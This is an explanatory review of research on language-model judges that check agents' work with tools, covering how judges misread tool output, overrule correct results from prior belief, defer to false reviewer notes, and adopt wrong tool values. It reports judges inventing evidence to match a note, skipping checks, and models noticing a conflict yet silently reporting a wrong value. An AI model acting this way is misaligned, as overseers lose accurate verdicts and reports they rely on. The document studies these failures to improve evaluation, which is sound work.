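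Web pages are often long, so for search tasks on *AJ-Bench* the model first summarized each page and then judged from the summary. (For DeepSeek, the developers switched off extended reasoning at this stage.) If the summary leaves out a release date, the judge can read the summary correctly and still be wrong about the page. Findeis and colleagues' fact checker has the same weakness.

### Why a judge's "no" can be worth more than its "yes"

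Chess is a cleaner test because software can settle many claims about a position exactly. *Hallucinations on the Board* (Hebbar, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes ACT-Eval, a system that scores written commentary on chess moves. A language model first splits the commentary into small factual claims. The judge, GPT-5.4, checks each claim with more than 15 tools, which can list the squares a piece attacks, test whether a move is legal, play out a sequence of moves, or consult the chess engine Stockfish. If a commentator writes that the queen on e4 attacks the bishop on b4, the judge can request the list of squares the queen attacks and look for b4. A claim counts as incorrect if any part of it fails.

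To check the judge, Hebbar and colleagues asked four experienced players to assess 50 of the cases it had judged. The players saw the engine's analysis but not the judge's verdicts. They agreed with 83 to 94 percent of its rejections but only 14 to 57 percent of its acceptances.

This asymmetry arises because one tool result is enough to refute a claim, as when b4 is missing from the list, while confirming a claim requires the judge to make every relevant call and see nothing wrong in any of them. The judge's instructions strengthen the effect, because they allow a rejection only when a tool result directly contradicts the claim. An acceptance therefore means roughly that nothing the judge looked up contradicted the claim, which is weak evidence if the judge looked up the wrong thing.

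The direction of the result is more reliable than the exact percentages. Hebbar and colleagues chose a sample of 50 claims, of which 35 were rejections and only 15 were acceptances. The figures of 14 and 57 percent fit 2 and 8 agreements out of 14 rather than 15, presumably because a player could answer "cannot determine", so a single claim moves the result by 7 points. The scoring rule also widens the gap. It counts a player's answer of "mostly correct" as incorrect, which raises agreement with rejections and lowers agreement with acceptances. This matches the judge's own strictness, but some of the disputed acceptances may have been nearly right.

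A second comparison avoids the borderline cases. All four players were highly confident that 29 of the 50 claims were wrong. Giving the judge tools cut the share of these errors it missed by more than half, from 48 percent to 21 percent.

Even so, the 21 percent miss rate probably understates the rate in ordinary use, because the sample contained so many rejections. The judge missed 6 clear errors among the 15 claims it accepted and caught 23 among the 35 it rejected. Across the commentaries in the main experiment, it accepted about half of the claims it could check. If it accepted 50 claims and rejected 50, with the same error rates as in the sample, it would miss 20 clear errors and catch 33, a miss rate of 38 percent. This correction is rough because the sample is small, but it could easily matter to anyone who uses the acceptances as a reward.

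Hebbar and colleagues also describe a misreading in the strict sense. The claim was that after a certain knight move, White "cannot prevent" the knight from going to b4 next. The judge sampled several replies by White and found that the move to b4 was still legal after each. This supports the claim, but the judge took it as a refutation. When Gemini 3.1 Pro was the judge, it tried the most natural preventive move, found that the move seriously damaged White's position, and accepted the claim. The tools returned correct results both times.

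Swapping the judge also changed the overall scores. Gemini's commentary had an error rate of 7.5 percent with GPT-5.4 as the judge and 3.2 percent with Gemini as the judge. For GPT-5.4's commentary, the rates were 9.5 and 12.8 percent. Each model gave its own commentary a lower error rate than the other model did, though both rated Gemini's commentary as more accurate. Both judges used the same chess engine, but despite its precision, the scores still depended on which model read its output.

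The form of the evidence also matters, because a chess engine's score can be correct without settling a specific claim, such as whether the queen attacks b4. GCC-Eval, an earlier method, gives the judge the engine's raw analysis and a human commentary on the move, and asks for ratings from 1 to 5. Hebbar and colleagues ran it on 451 commentaries in which, according to ACT-Eval, at least half of the checkable statements were false. GCC-Eval gave a third of them a 4 or 5 for relevance. This isn't simply an error rate, since relevance differs from accuracy, but GCC-Eval rated each model's inaccurate commentaries about as highly as that model's other commentaries.

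### What makes output hard to read

The mistakes described so far involve chess, programming and interpreting instructions as well as reading tool output. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (Kate, Rizk and colleagues, 2025) isolates the reading step. The models it tested answered questions instead of judging responses, but a judge has to do the same reading before it can score anything.

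Kate and colleagues collected real replies from web services for hotel bookings, car rentals, flight seats, company filings and shoe shopping. The replies were in JSON, a text format that nests labelled fields inside one another, and averaged between 24,000 and 74,000 characters depending on the service. The researchers wrote 1,298 questions with known answers and put them to 15 models. Answering required finding one value, listing every entry that met a condition, or computing a result from many entries. The highest accuracy was 77 percent. Part of the shortfall came from answers in the wrong format, but scores were still well below 90 percent under a more lenient measure.

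Several features made the replies harder to read:

- Length. When the reply grew from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens, GPT-4o's accuracy dropped by 7 percent and Mistral Large's by 91 percent.
- Position. Models did better when the relevant record came near the end of the reply. Moving it changed accuracy by 5 percent for GPT-4o and by 75 percent for Mistral Large.
- Similar neighbours. Asked for the area of one type of hotel room, a model gave the area of another. One service had three fields called "name", "room_name" and "name_without_policy", and models mixed them up.
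- Work left to do. Questions that needed filtering or calculation went better for all 15 models when they wrote a program to parse the reply instead of reading it themselves.

Kate and colleagues then removed everything that wasn't needed to answer each question, cutting the average reply from about 61,000 characters to 5,000. Accuracy rose by 8 to 38 points, depending on the model. They used the answer key to decide what to keep, which nobody could do in practice, so these gains are an upper limit on what tidying can achieve. Still, many of the errors came from clutter, since the same models could answer the same questions without it.

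These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones presumably make fewer mistakes. The effect of length depends heavily on the model, as the difference between GPT-4o and Mistral Large shows. I expect the order of difficulty to hold longer than the percentages, but the study can't show whether it will.

Models don't always carry even a short, correct result through to their conclusion. In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025) asked four reasoning models to predict the output of short Python programs. The models were right 85 to 98 percent of the time, and calculation errors were the most common cause of failure. For 439 of these errors, the researchers wrote the miscalculated step as a line of Python, ran it, and gave the model the true result and the sound part of its earlier reasoning, then had it finish the problem again.

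Even with the correct number supplied, the model still got 181 of the 439 problems wrong. In some cases it failed to work the number into its reasoning. In others it had also misjudged a loop or a branch, which the number could not correct, and sometimes it made a new error. Abdollahi and colleagues don't report how many cases fall under each cause, so at most 41 percent were failures to use a correct result. These models had already got all of these problems wrong, so the rate in ordinary use would be much lower.

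Their wider collection of failures includes 116 cases in which a model reasoned correctly and then misreported its answer. One model derived the string "aaayyyaba" but wrote "aaayyyaab". A judge can make the same kind of mistake when it copies a number or an identifier from a tool result.

### Output that judges read almost perfectly

The error rate is far lower under good conditions. In *VAmoS Part Deux*, Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) test voice agents on simulated calls to an electricity company. They work for Veris AI, which sells the simulation platform. A judge reads the call transcript and the log of the agent's actions, and checks specific requirements, such as whether the agent quoted a payment plan before creating it.

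In a trial on 97 calls, Meyer and colleagues ran the same 744 checks with a conventional program and with two language models. One model agreed with the program on 99.1 percent of the checks and the other on 98.9 percent. On the 248 checks that required only the log of tool calls and results, each model disagreed with the program once.

Agreement with a program is an imperfect measure of accuracy, because the program can be wrong. When the researchers reviewed the disagreements, the language model was right in 7 cases and the program in 8. All the program's errors came from parsing speech, such as mistaking a postal code for a quantity. The models' errors were closer to misreading. In one case, the model missed that an agent had switched a setting off and on again, and in another, the verdict contradicted the evidence the model had just quoted.

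An earlier judge, which worked from requirements written as prose, agreed with the program on the overall result of 76 out of 88 calls. Agreement rose to 85 out of 88 with explicit checks, each with the expected value, the permitted tolerance and the relevant part of the call. Meyer and colleagues changed the wording and the evidence together, so it is unclear which helped more.

In the later, larger run, an audit of 72 calls, balanced between passes and failures, found no wrong verdicts. A search through 116 calls that already looked suspicious found 43 that the judge had wrongly failed and 1 that it had wrongly passed. Many of these errors came from faults in the log, which sometimes lacked a tool result or gave it an earlier time than the call that produced it.

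The errors ran in the opposite direction from those in chess, perhaps because the two judges treat missing evidence differently. The call judge fails a call unless the log shows that each requirement was met, whereas the chess judge passes a claim unless its checks show that the claim is false. The researchers didn't search for suspicious calls at random, however, and may have found more wrong failures because they were looking for them.

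Ishmam and Marino (2026) report an even higher figure in *TIMEWARP*, which tests agents on websites rebuilt in the styles of different decades. Their fixed checking programs agreed with a GPT-5.1 judge on 99.87 percent of the 768 attempts they collected for training. However, 757 of those attempts had succeeded, so a judge that passed everything would have agreed about 98.6 percent of the time. Only the 11 failures could reveal a lenient judge. A comparison with human verdicts on 200 randomly chosen attempts is more informative, and it found 98.5 percent agreement.

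The judge's task was also about as easy as judging tasks get. It saw a question, a reference answer and the agent's answer, and many of the reference answers were a single word or number, such as "Two" for how many sound bars cost less than 150 dollars. In one of its few known errors, it required a list to be in an order that the question had not clearly asked for. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) describes a similar set-up, in which a manual check of 30 verdicts found one mistake. The judge had ignored the reference answer and relied on its own knowledge, which is closer to overruling the reference than to misreading it.

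In the easy cases, the judge knows what to look for. The call judge knew which value to check and where to find it, while the judge of the VoteNet repair had to work out which of several hundred lines could be wrong. Length alone doesn't explain the difference, since the log of a phone call can be long too. The easy outputs also bear directly on the criterion. A log entry that records a payment of 65.52 dollars settles whether the agent took that payment, whereas a judge given a list of legal chess moves must analyze them further to decide whether White can prevent something.

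Omissions are harder for a judge to catch than contradictions, because a wrong amount appears in the output, while a missing action, an unchecked layer or a test that never ran leaves nothing to notice. If a judge received a log in which every test passed but the relevant test was missing, it could report each line accurately and still approve a broken program.

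## Why would a judge overrule a result it has read correctly?

A judge that overrules a correct result after reading it correctly must have given something else more weight. Experiments have isolated two candidates: the judge's prior belief, meaning what the model would have answered from its training alone, and someone else's opinion of the response. Tidier tool output won't prevent this error, because the judge has already read the output correctly.

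A high overall agreement rate can hide this kind of error. Suppose a tool confirms what the judge already believed in 95 cases out of 100 and contradicts it in the other 5. A judge that overrules the tool all 5 times still agrees with it 95 percent of the time, although the tool never changed a verdict. The informative experiments therefore deliberately give the judge tool results that contradict what it already believes.

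### Prior belief

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) changed the reference answers given to judges. The judges receive a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and are told to mark the candidate against the reference. For each question, the researchers prepared an original reference and a false one, plus a candidate answer matching each. For example, for the question of who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, the original reference is Shere Khan and the false one is Bing Russell, a name taken from the answer to another question.

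This gives four pairings of reference and candidate. The candidate should pass in the two pairings where it matches the reference and fail in the other two. If $\text{ACC}^{o}$ is the judge's accuracy with the original references and $\text{ACC}^{s}$ its accuracy with the swapped ones, the gap is

$$\text{RPAG} = \text{ACC}^{o} - \text{ACC}^{s}$$

The reference-polarity accuracy gap (RPAG) is zero for a judge that only compares the two texts. A judge that rejects every candidate has 50 percent accuracy, since half of them should fail.

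Lee and colleagues tested thirteen judges on four sets of questions. The drops were usually largest on SciQ, a set of science questions, when the false reference was a random answer of the same type. The table gives percentages for five of the judges. The last two columns cover only the swapped references, and a perfect judge would score 100 in the first of them and 0 in the second.

| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, swapped reference | Passes the answer that matches the reference | Passes the true answer, which doesn't match |
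|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 14.0 | 14.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0 | 36.2 | 30.3 | 57.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7 | 35.1 | 47.1 | 76.9 |
| Qwen-3-4B, thinking version | 98.3 | 58.3 | 92.7 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 98.8 | 8.2 |

The judges fail in different ways. GPT-4o rejected almost everything, as if an answer had to match both the reference and the model's own belief. If it had graded from memory alone, it would have passed the true answers. Qwen-2.5-72B came closer to grading from memory, and the small thinking model (one trained to reason before it answers) passed most answers that matched either the reference or its own belief. If a tool is right and the judge's belief is wrong, a judge that behaves like GPT-4o fails good responses, while one that behaves like the small model passes bad responses that share its mistake.

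GPT-5 lost only 2.3 points here and at most 2.8 on any of the four question sets. Lee and colleagues say the weakness persists in larger models, which is true of the open models they tested. But GPT-5, which is no longer a recent model, shows that a model can be nearly free of it.

Lee and colleagues ran a control to test whether the conflict with belief caused the gap, or whether the judges just handle unusual references badly. They took questions on which the judge's own answer differed from the original reference, and replaced the reference with the judge's answer. The gap fell to nearly zero, so the judges could follow a changed reference when it matched their own answer.

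The control also suggests that disagreement alone isn't enough to make a judge overrule a reference. In the control cases, the judge disagreed with the *original* reference, so if any disagreement led to overruling, accuracy should have been much worse with the original than with the swap. It was about the same. Some of these disagreements were trivial ("separationism" against "secularism"), and a model is probably less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

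Asking for reasoning did not reliably help. When GPT-4o had to reason step by step, its gap on SciQ with random swaps grew from 48.7 to 66.2 points. With plausible false references written by GPT-5, the gap shrank from 22.0 to 17.8. An explicit instruction to rely only on the reference reduced the random-swap gap to 34.1, which is still large. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them the judge explicitly cited its own knowledge. In the Mowgli case, the judge read the reference correctly but called it incorrect, gave Shere Khan as the right answer, and failed the candidate that matched the reference.

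### From answer keys to tools

A reference answer is a fair stand-in for tool output here because both are text the judge is supposed to rely on, and both can contradict what it learned in training. A reference answer is also so short that the judge is very unlikely to misread it, which is rarely true of a test log.

The comparison is limited, though, because the swapped references were false. A judge that refuses to accept Bing Russell has broken its instructions but is right about *The Jungle Book*, while a judge that overrules a correct tool is wrong. A judge also writes its own tool calls and knows where the result came from, which could make it more trusting. And many tool outputs concern things the model can have no belief about, such as the length of a poem written a minute ago.

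ToolFailBench, the test by Soni in which a tool's answer contradicts what a model would probably remember, comes closer to the real situation because the model makes the call itself. It has 750 such questions in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. Of 19 models, 17 called the tool and then ignored the result on less than 6 percent of the questions. The exceptions were the two Llama-3.1 models, and the smaller one, Llama-3.1-8B, ignored the result on 30 percent. (These shares include questions on which the model never called the tool. Among the questions where Llama-3.1-8B did call it, the share was about 38 percent.)

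Those rates are far lower than the failure rates in most of the answer-key experiment. One likely reason is that the agent's task is easier. It only has to report the returned value, while a judge has to use that value against a response that may look right. The agent also has less reason to doubt the value, since a share price can change but the identity of Mowgli's enemy is fixed.

The median rate among the 17 models was 12.2 percent in finance and 0.7 percent in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that models have stronger associations with share prices and market values, which fits the idea of prior belief. But the rule behind these rates counts any answer that leaves out the returned value, so it can't show that the model used a remembered value instead. The rule can also fail to match a faithful paraphrase, so some of the 12.2 percent may be the returned numbers written differently. Finance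 was also the field in which the rule and two language models agreed least about how to label the answers.

### Somebody else's opinion

In practice, a judge often receives more than the task and the response, such as a reviewer's comment or the output of a cheaper model that screened the work first. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested what happens when such a comment is wrong and the judge has the tools to check it.

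Four judges assessed recorded attempts from a set of software repairs, a set of command-line tasks and *AJ-Bench*. Depending on the task, they could query the database, run code, open files or search the web. Each judge assessed every attempt three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. The researchers then added a short note claiming, without evidence, that a qualified reviewer had already reached the opposite verdict, and had the judge assess the attempt three more times.

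In one case, an agent had to add 200 customer records to a database. Without the note, the judge counted the new rows, checked individual records, and passed the attempt with a confidence of 0.99. With the note, it ran the same kinds of checks and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success. Then it added, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence", and failed the attempt.

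The next table adds up the published counts for each judge over all five datasets.

| Judge | Accuracy without the note | Right verdicts that the note overturned | Wrong verdicts that the note corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 287 of 747 (38%) | 150 of 232 (65%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 78 of 731 (11%) | 81 of 247 (33%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 169 of 707 (24%) | 126 of 273 (46%) |
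| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 196 of 691 (28%) | 120 of 289 (42%) |

Brown and colleagues put the effect at up to 40 percent of correct verdicts, which matches the average for Opus 4.7 over the five datasets. On individual datasets, the figure ranges from 3 percent, for Sonnet 4.6 on software repairs, to 77 percent, for Qwen3-235B on database tasks (36 of 47 verdicts). The 3 percent may understate the effect on Sonnet 4.6, because the model was judging repairs it had produced itself. Opus 4.7 was the most accurate of the four judges without the note, but it would be the least accurate, at 47.0 percent, if the note appeared only where it was false.

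Every judge gave way more often when its first verdict was wrong than when it was right, so the evidence still had some influence. Deferring can be reasonable, since these judges were wrong about a quarter of the time or more and a real expert might well know better. Deference is much harder to defend when the judge has counted 200 rows and the note offers nothing that could explain the count away.

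Even when the note's writer admitted to having barely looked, the judge overturned 8 percent of correct verdicts, compared with 26 percent when the note was confident. On four of the five datasets, false claims of failure did more damage than false claims of success. In web-search tasks, the judge overturned 53 percent of correct verdicts contradicted by a false claim of failure, compared with 14 percent for false claims of success. A judge looking for a reason to fail an attempt needs only one, and most attempts contain something to object to.

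Brown and colleagues suggest that judges may resist better when they can run tests to check the work, as with software repairs. The counts support this for Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-235B but not for the other two judges. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, lost 36 percent of its correct verdicts on software repairs but only 6 percent on web searches.

### What the judge does with the note

To find out how the verdicts changed, Brown and colleagues had three language models compare each overturned verdict with the same judge's run without the note. The models sorted the failures into three types:

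- *Over-trust*: the judge investigates properly, reaches the right conclusion, and then changes its verdict to match the note.
- *Hallucination*: the judge makes up evidence or a requirement that supports the note. One judge confirmed that an agent had sorted nine files correctly by size, then failed the attempt because the files were supposedly in a backup folder and not the real one. Its own check had shown that the folder was the right one.
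- *Under-investigation*: the judge stops at the first sign that the note is right. An agent had to analyze a database of about 300,000 employees but invented a table of 12 and analyzed that. Without a note, the judge counted the rows in the real tables and scored the work 25 out of 100 for completeness. After reading that the work was complete, it never made that count, and scored it 95.

Of the three types of failure, only over-trust is overruling in the strict sense. It accounted for 67 percent of the harmful changes for Sonnet 4.6 and 75 percent for the Opus model, the two Claude judges. The two open-weight judges' failures were spread more evenly over the three types. The exact shares are somewhat uncertain because language models sorted the failures, including an Opus model that also broke ties. The pattern is still clear in the transcripts, as in the database case.

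Over-trust is often less blatant than in that case. A judge had to decide whether an agent had correctly identified five instruments in the Metropolitan Museum. The agent had called one of them a huqin, while the museum calls it an erhu, which is a type of huqin. In one run without the note, the judge mentioned this and passed the answer. With the note, it looked up the same pages, got identical results and mentioned the same fact, but called the identification incorrect. The criterion was loose enough to support either verdict.

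The more turns the Claude judges took after reading the note, the more often they gave up a correct verdict, although the correlations were weak (0.21 and 0.23). The correlations were negative for the other two judges. Nobody controlled the number of turns, so difficult cases may have caused both the longer investigations and the changed verdicts. Even so, telling a judge to look harder seems unlikely to solve the problem.

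### Remedies and what they cost

Brown and colleagues tried four remedies on Sonnet 4.6. The first adds one line telling the judge that earlier reviews may be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion. The second requires it to cite a specific observation for every requirement. The third is a page of advice distilled from the judge's past runs. In the fourth, a second pass without tools overturns any failing verdict that doesn't cite a specific fault.

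| Remedy | Right verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| Warning line | 5% | 12% |
| Cited evidence | 16% | 19% |
| Advice from past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Second pass | 16% | 29% |

(The 18 percent is higher than the 11 percent in the earlier counts, presumably because the two analyses pool the data differently.)

The warning line works best and costs almost nothing to add, but it also removes more than half of the useful corrections. Whether that is a good trade depends on the notes. Take only the notes that contradict the judge, and let $q$ be the share of them that are right. The line prevents 13 points of harm where the judge was right and loses 18 points of benefit where it was wrong, so it raises accuracy when

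$$13\,(1-q) > 18\,q$$

which means when $q$ is below about 42 percent. A developer whose first reviewers are better than that, in the cases where they disagree with the judge, would lose accuracy by adding the line.

Some of the lost corrections weren't worth having. Across the four judges, 29 percent of the corrections came from a judge deferring to the note and happening to be right, and 38 percent came from a judge weighing the same evidence differently. In the other 33 percent, the note prompted a check that the judge had skipped. In one of these cases, a website had blocked the judge from a list of films. Without the note, the judge assumed that the agent's claim about the list was plausible. When it had the note, it found an archived copy and saw that the film wasn't there. An ideal remedy would keep only this last kind of correction, but none of the four remedies does. The results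 are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers wrote the warning line and the advice knowing what kind of note the judge would see.

### Ruling against evidence on the judge's own list

A judge can go against its evidence without any note. *Cherry-pick Override* includes claims with mixed evidence, such as the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, for which the dataset gives "conflicting" as the correct verdict. The evidence on masks refutes the claim for healthy people but qualifies that refutation for patients with lung disease who wear a tight-fitting mask for a long time. A panel of three judges read both parts and returned "refuted", with an average confidence of 0.96.

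Four newer judges ruled firmly one way on 21 to 48 percent of 150 such claims, even though their instructions explained the "conflicting" verdict at length and gave three worked examples of it. When the instructions only listed the four possible verdicts and briefly defined each, the rates rose to between 59 and 64 percent.

Failure to notice the conflict explains only part of the overruling. *Cherry-pick Override* gave each judge the same evidence in a fresh conversation and asked only whether it contained both material support and material refutation. GPT-5.6 Terra found both for 29 of the 44 claims on which it had ruled one way, and Claude Sonnet 5 for 28 of 45, quoting both sides each time. On claims where a firm verdict was correct, they found both only 8 and 12 percent of the time, respectively. The check didn't work reliably for the two open-weight judges. Before ruling, the judges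 had also often listed evidence against their own verdicts. GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 18 of 27 one-way rulings and Claude Sonnet 5 in 23 of 33, typically listing two such items.

Listing the evidence reduced the one-way rulings for three of the four judges. For GPT-5.6 Terra, it removed 17 of them but added 11 false "conflicting" verdicts on claims where the evidence pointed one way. Most of the apparent improvement in judgment came from a general shift towards the cautious verdict.

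Prior belief may influence the rulings, since most models were probably trained on a good deal of text about face masks, but the experiment doesn't measure it. The judges also ruled firmly at similar rates when the evidence was missing, which suggests that they tend to avoid neutral verdicts more generally. Some of the rulings may be defensible, because when two people reviewed 20 of the claims as a trial, there was no claim that both considered conflicting.

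### Judges that follow a wrong reference

In *Judges Follow the Reference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite of the excessive distrust of references that the evidence so far might suggest. Their judges check the values in an agent's tool calls. For example, before an agent requests the details of a rental car, the judge decides whether the call contains the right vehicle number.

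The judge can consult a reference, written by another language model, that states what each value should be and where it comes from. Where the reference gave the correct value, Ma and colleagues replaced it with a wrong one and left the rest of the text unchanged. On two datasets where the wrong values were real models' mistakes, all four judges then accepted correct values less often, by 15 to 57 percentage points, and wrong values more often, by 20 to 58 points. Before the change, the judges scored a correct value above a wrong one at least 92 percent of the time. Afterwards, they did so 43 to 78 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent.

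The judges also favored values that weren't presented as a formal reference. In another test, the developers had cut off a search result before the correct value, while a wrong value remained visible. All four judges tended to score the wrong value higher, and preferred the correct one only 27 to 40 percent of the time. Three of them also received the full text, and with it they distinguished correct from wrong values almost perfectly. They had lacked the information they needed and accepted the value they could see, which is closer to adoption than to overruling.

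### Does the strength of the belief explain the difference?

An obvious explanation is that a model has no prior belief about a vehicle number it has never seen, such as "657356933", but has a strong one about who Mowgli's enemy is. If so, overruling should increase as the belief gets stronger, and several results show this.

Lee and colleagues sorted one set of questions by how quickly the answers change. The gap was small for fast-changing facts and larger for facts that never change, which a model has had more opportunity to learn. It was also larger when they replaced a person's name with a famous one, such as Elizabeth II, than with an obscure one. A model has learned enough about Elizabeth II to rule out that she was a goalkeeper.

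The third dataset of Ma and colleagues fits too. Its wrong values were produced by a mechanical rule, and without a reference the judges accepted at most 11 percent of them. When the reference contained a wrong value, acceptance of that value rose by at most 20 percentage points, yet three of the four judges accepted the correct value much less often. They often rejected both values, as GPT-4o did in the answer-key experiment.

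Differences between the models are unlikely to fully explain the different results. Both experiments used Qwen3 models without extended reasoning. With random swaps on SciQ, Qwen-3-4B and Qwen-3-30B passed only 18 and 15 percent, respectively, of the answers that matched the reference. Qwen3-8B, which is between them in size, followed the wrong references for tool calls.

But belief in the right answer can't be the only factor. Lee and colleagues used the same SciQ questions for random and plausible swaps, so the judge's belief in the original answer was the same in both. Llama-3.3-70B lost 59.8 points with random references and 13.2 with plausible ones. The judges had already rejected all the plausible references as answers, so the difference probably lies in *how* wrong the reference looked. "Iceland is made up of a series of glaciers" is false but sounds like an answer, while "Bing Russell"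 does not. The relevant factor seems to be the judge's confidence that the reference is wrong, which depends on both the reference and what the judge knows.

GPT-5 is harder to explain this way. It presumably knows the SciQ material at least as well as GPT-4o does, yet it followed the false references almost every time. So models must also differ in how much weight they give the text over their own knowledge, and training can apparently change that. Reasoning may explain part of the difference, but the evidence is uneven. The thinking version of Qwen-3-30B lost 13.8 points and the ordinary version lost 49.3, but the thinking and ordinary versions of Qwen-3-4B lost 40.0 and 44.3.

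Belief strength thus explains a good part of the contrast, though the two experiments differ in other ways. The references for tool calls came with a stated source, which may have made them more convincing than an answer without one. A cleaner test would first ask a judge the question and record its confidence, then let it call a tool whose correct result contradicts its answer. If belief strength is the cause, the judge should overrule the tool most often where it was most confident, and hardly ever on a word count.

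## What does the judge do when the tool is wrong?

Overruling is a mistake when the tool is right, but a judge that never overrules passes on all of the tool's errors.

Programs that check an agent's work can go wrong by demanding something the task doesn't require. *VerifierBench* (2026) gives examples from checking programs that coding agents wrote. In a banking task, one program permitted only the calls on its list. The list left out a harmless look-up, so the program rejected all nine correct solutions in the test. In a retail task, another program searched for office items by keyword. Its keywords didn't cover headphones, so it counted only two items and rejected nine more correct solutions. A judge that read the task could have seen that both programs were wrong.

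Such errors may be rare overall. *MultiVerse* (2026), which tests agents on tasks that people might delegate to them, compared its code checks with a language-model judge that was given the same database changes. From a sample of the disagreements, a language model estimated that the code had wrongly rejected 2.1 percent of attempts before it was corrected.

When the tool errs this rarely, overruling can easily do more harm than good. Let $e$ be the share of the tool's pass-or-fail verdicts that are wrong, $a$ the probability that the judge overrules a wrong one, and $b$ the probability that it overrules a right one. Overruling raises accuracy only if

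$$e\,a > (1-e)\,b$$

With the tool's error rate $e$ at 2.1 percent, even a judge that catches every tool error lowers accuracy if it overrules more than about 2 percent of the tool's correct verdicts. The judge therefore has to be good at telling when the tool is wrong.

### The broken calculator

In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models notice a wrong tool result that comes without an error message. They gave five models 300 arithmetic problems, such as 9 × (20 + 7), with a calculator's output. In the broken version, they changed a digit, the size of the number or its sign. The models often copied the wrong number and made up a justification for it, and their accuracy was as much as 47 percent lower than without a calculator.

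When the models reasoned before answering, a short warning that the tool can be wrong raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46 to 81 percent and GPT-4's from 86 to 89 percent.

In a variant closer to judging, the models only had to accept or reject each calculator output, and half of the outputs were correct. GPT-4 was right 92 percent of the time and the smaller Command-R 62 percent. After a warning, the smaller models rejected far more outputs, including correct ones, and Command-R's accuracy rose only to 64 percent. Reasoning first didn't always help either. Most of the mistakes it led to were rejections of correct outputs, because the model had miscopied the equation in its reasoning.

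The larger models spotted most of the wrong outputs even for problems they couldn't solve themselves. This is encouraging for judges, because it means a model doesn't always need to know the answer to see that a result is wrong.

### Models that know the answer and report the tool's

These models are old, and newer ones are much better at arithmetic. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with three tools and found that they still adopt wrong results. The models answered questions rather than grading responses. The table gives average percentages for plausible errors.

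| Tool | What the researchers altered | Wrong result adopted | Adopted although the model could answer correctly alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | The answer to a factual question | 68.0 | 56.4 |
| Sub-agent (another model that summarizes documents) | One main claim in the summary | 40.1 | 26.8 |
| Code executor | Every number in the output, by up to a factor of two and often with the sign reversed | 35.5 | 33.5 |

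Yang and colleagues call the figure in the last column the override rate. In an override, the tool's wrong result replaces the model's right answer, so it is a kind of adoption and the opposite of overruling the tool.

The averages hide large differences between models. GPT-5.4-nano and Muse-Glimmer-30B each solved about 93 percent of the arithmetic problems without a tool. On the problems each could solve, GPT-5.4-nano adopted the wrong output 60.2 percent of the time and Muse-Glimmer-30B 4.7 percent. Being able to solve a problem evidently isn't enough to make a model reject a wrong result. The prompt told the models to use the executor, and some may have treated reporting its output as part of the task.

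Larger errors were easier to catch, but the models still adopted 24.5 percent of the numbers that the researchers changed by factors between about 2 and 101.

The model often detected that something was wrong. Full reasoning is available for two Qwen models. When the smaller one adopted a wrong number from the code executor, its final reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88 percent of cases and contained the correct value in 73 percent, but it warned the user in none of the 355 cases. For the larger model, the figures were 96 and 64 percent, and it warned the user in 12 of 173 cases. The correct-value figures include cases where the model mentioned the value only to dismiss it. The other models' reasoning is harder to assess because their providers release only summaries.

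Yang and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of three models, and these separated correct tool outputs from altered ones almost perfectly. The classifiers may be detecting odd-looking numbers, so this doesn't prove that the models represented the outputs as false. But it fits with the reasoning traces, in which the failure often comes after the model has detected the conflict. The judges that counted 200 database rows and then deferred to a reviewer's note failed at the same point.

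How a result reaches the model can matter more than its content. In a comparison with six models, agents adopted 40.2 percent of wrong numbers when their own call to the code executor returned them, but 1.8 percent when the user supplied the same outputs in the prompt. Adoption did not drop in this way for search results or summaries. The set-ups also differed in other ways, such as whether the model could call a tool. Even so, the result suggests that judges might have trusted Lee and colleagues' answer keys more if their own tools had returned them.

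Instructions helped somewhat. Telling the models to check conflicting results with further tool calls lowered adoption of the code executor's wrong output from 40.2 to 30.4 percent and did not reduce accuracy when the output was correct. Telling them to compare search results with their own knowledge lowered adoption of wrong results from 75.4 to 67.6 percent, but accuracy with correct results also fell, from 94.2 to 90.9 percent. Even if every adoption it prevented had led to a right answer, this instruction would raise overall accuracy only if more than about 30 percent of search results were wrong.

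Stronger models had the same weakness in a smaller test on web search. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted 49 to 59 percent of plausible wrong answers. The rate was 33 to 40 percent on questions they had answered correctly without the tool.

### Faults with and without an error message

Models handle a broken tool much better when it returns an error message. Kraishan (*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, 2026) inserted one fault at a time into the tools of six models working on tasks such as travel booking. In some trials the tool returned an error message because a call had timed out, a tool was missing or a parameter had been renamed. In others it returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number off by 20 to 60 percent or a list with one item missing.

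The agents reported a problem in 91.3 percent of trials with an error message and 58.8 percent of trials with a silent fault. They also reported a problem in 26.8 percent of trials where nothing had gone wrong, so some of their reports in the silent-fault trials probably had nothing to do with the fault. On the other hand, an agent that noticed the fault but didn't mention it counted as having missed it.

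Reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts, although they were more likely to change their next action. An instruction to check every result made no clear difference in the one pair of models that received it. Kraishan suggests that the warning worked in the calculator study because those models had only one output to assess, whereas the agents also had a plan to carry out. If so, a warning should help a judge assessing one word count more than it helps an agentic judge in the middle of a long investigation.

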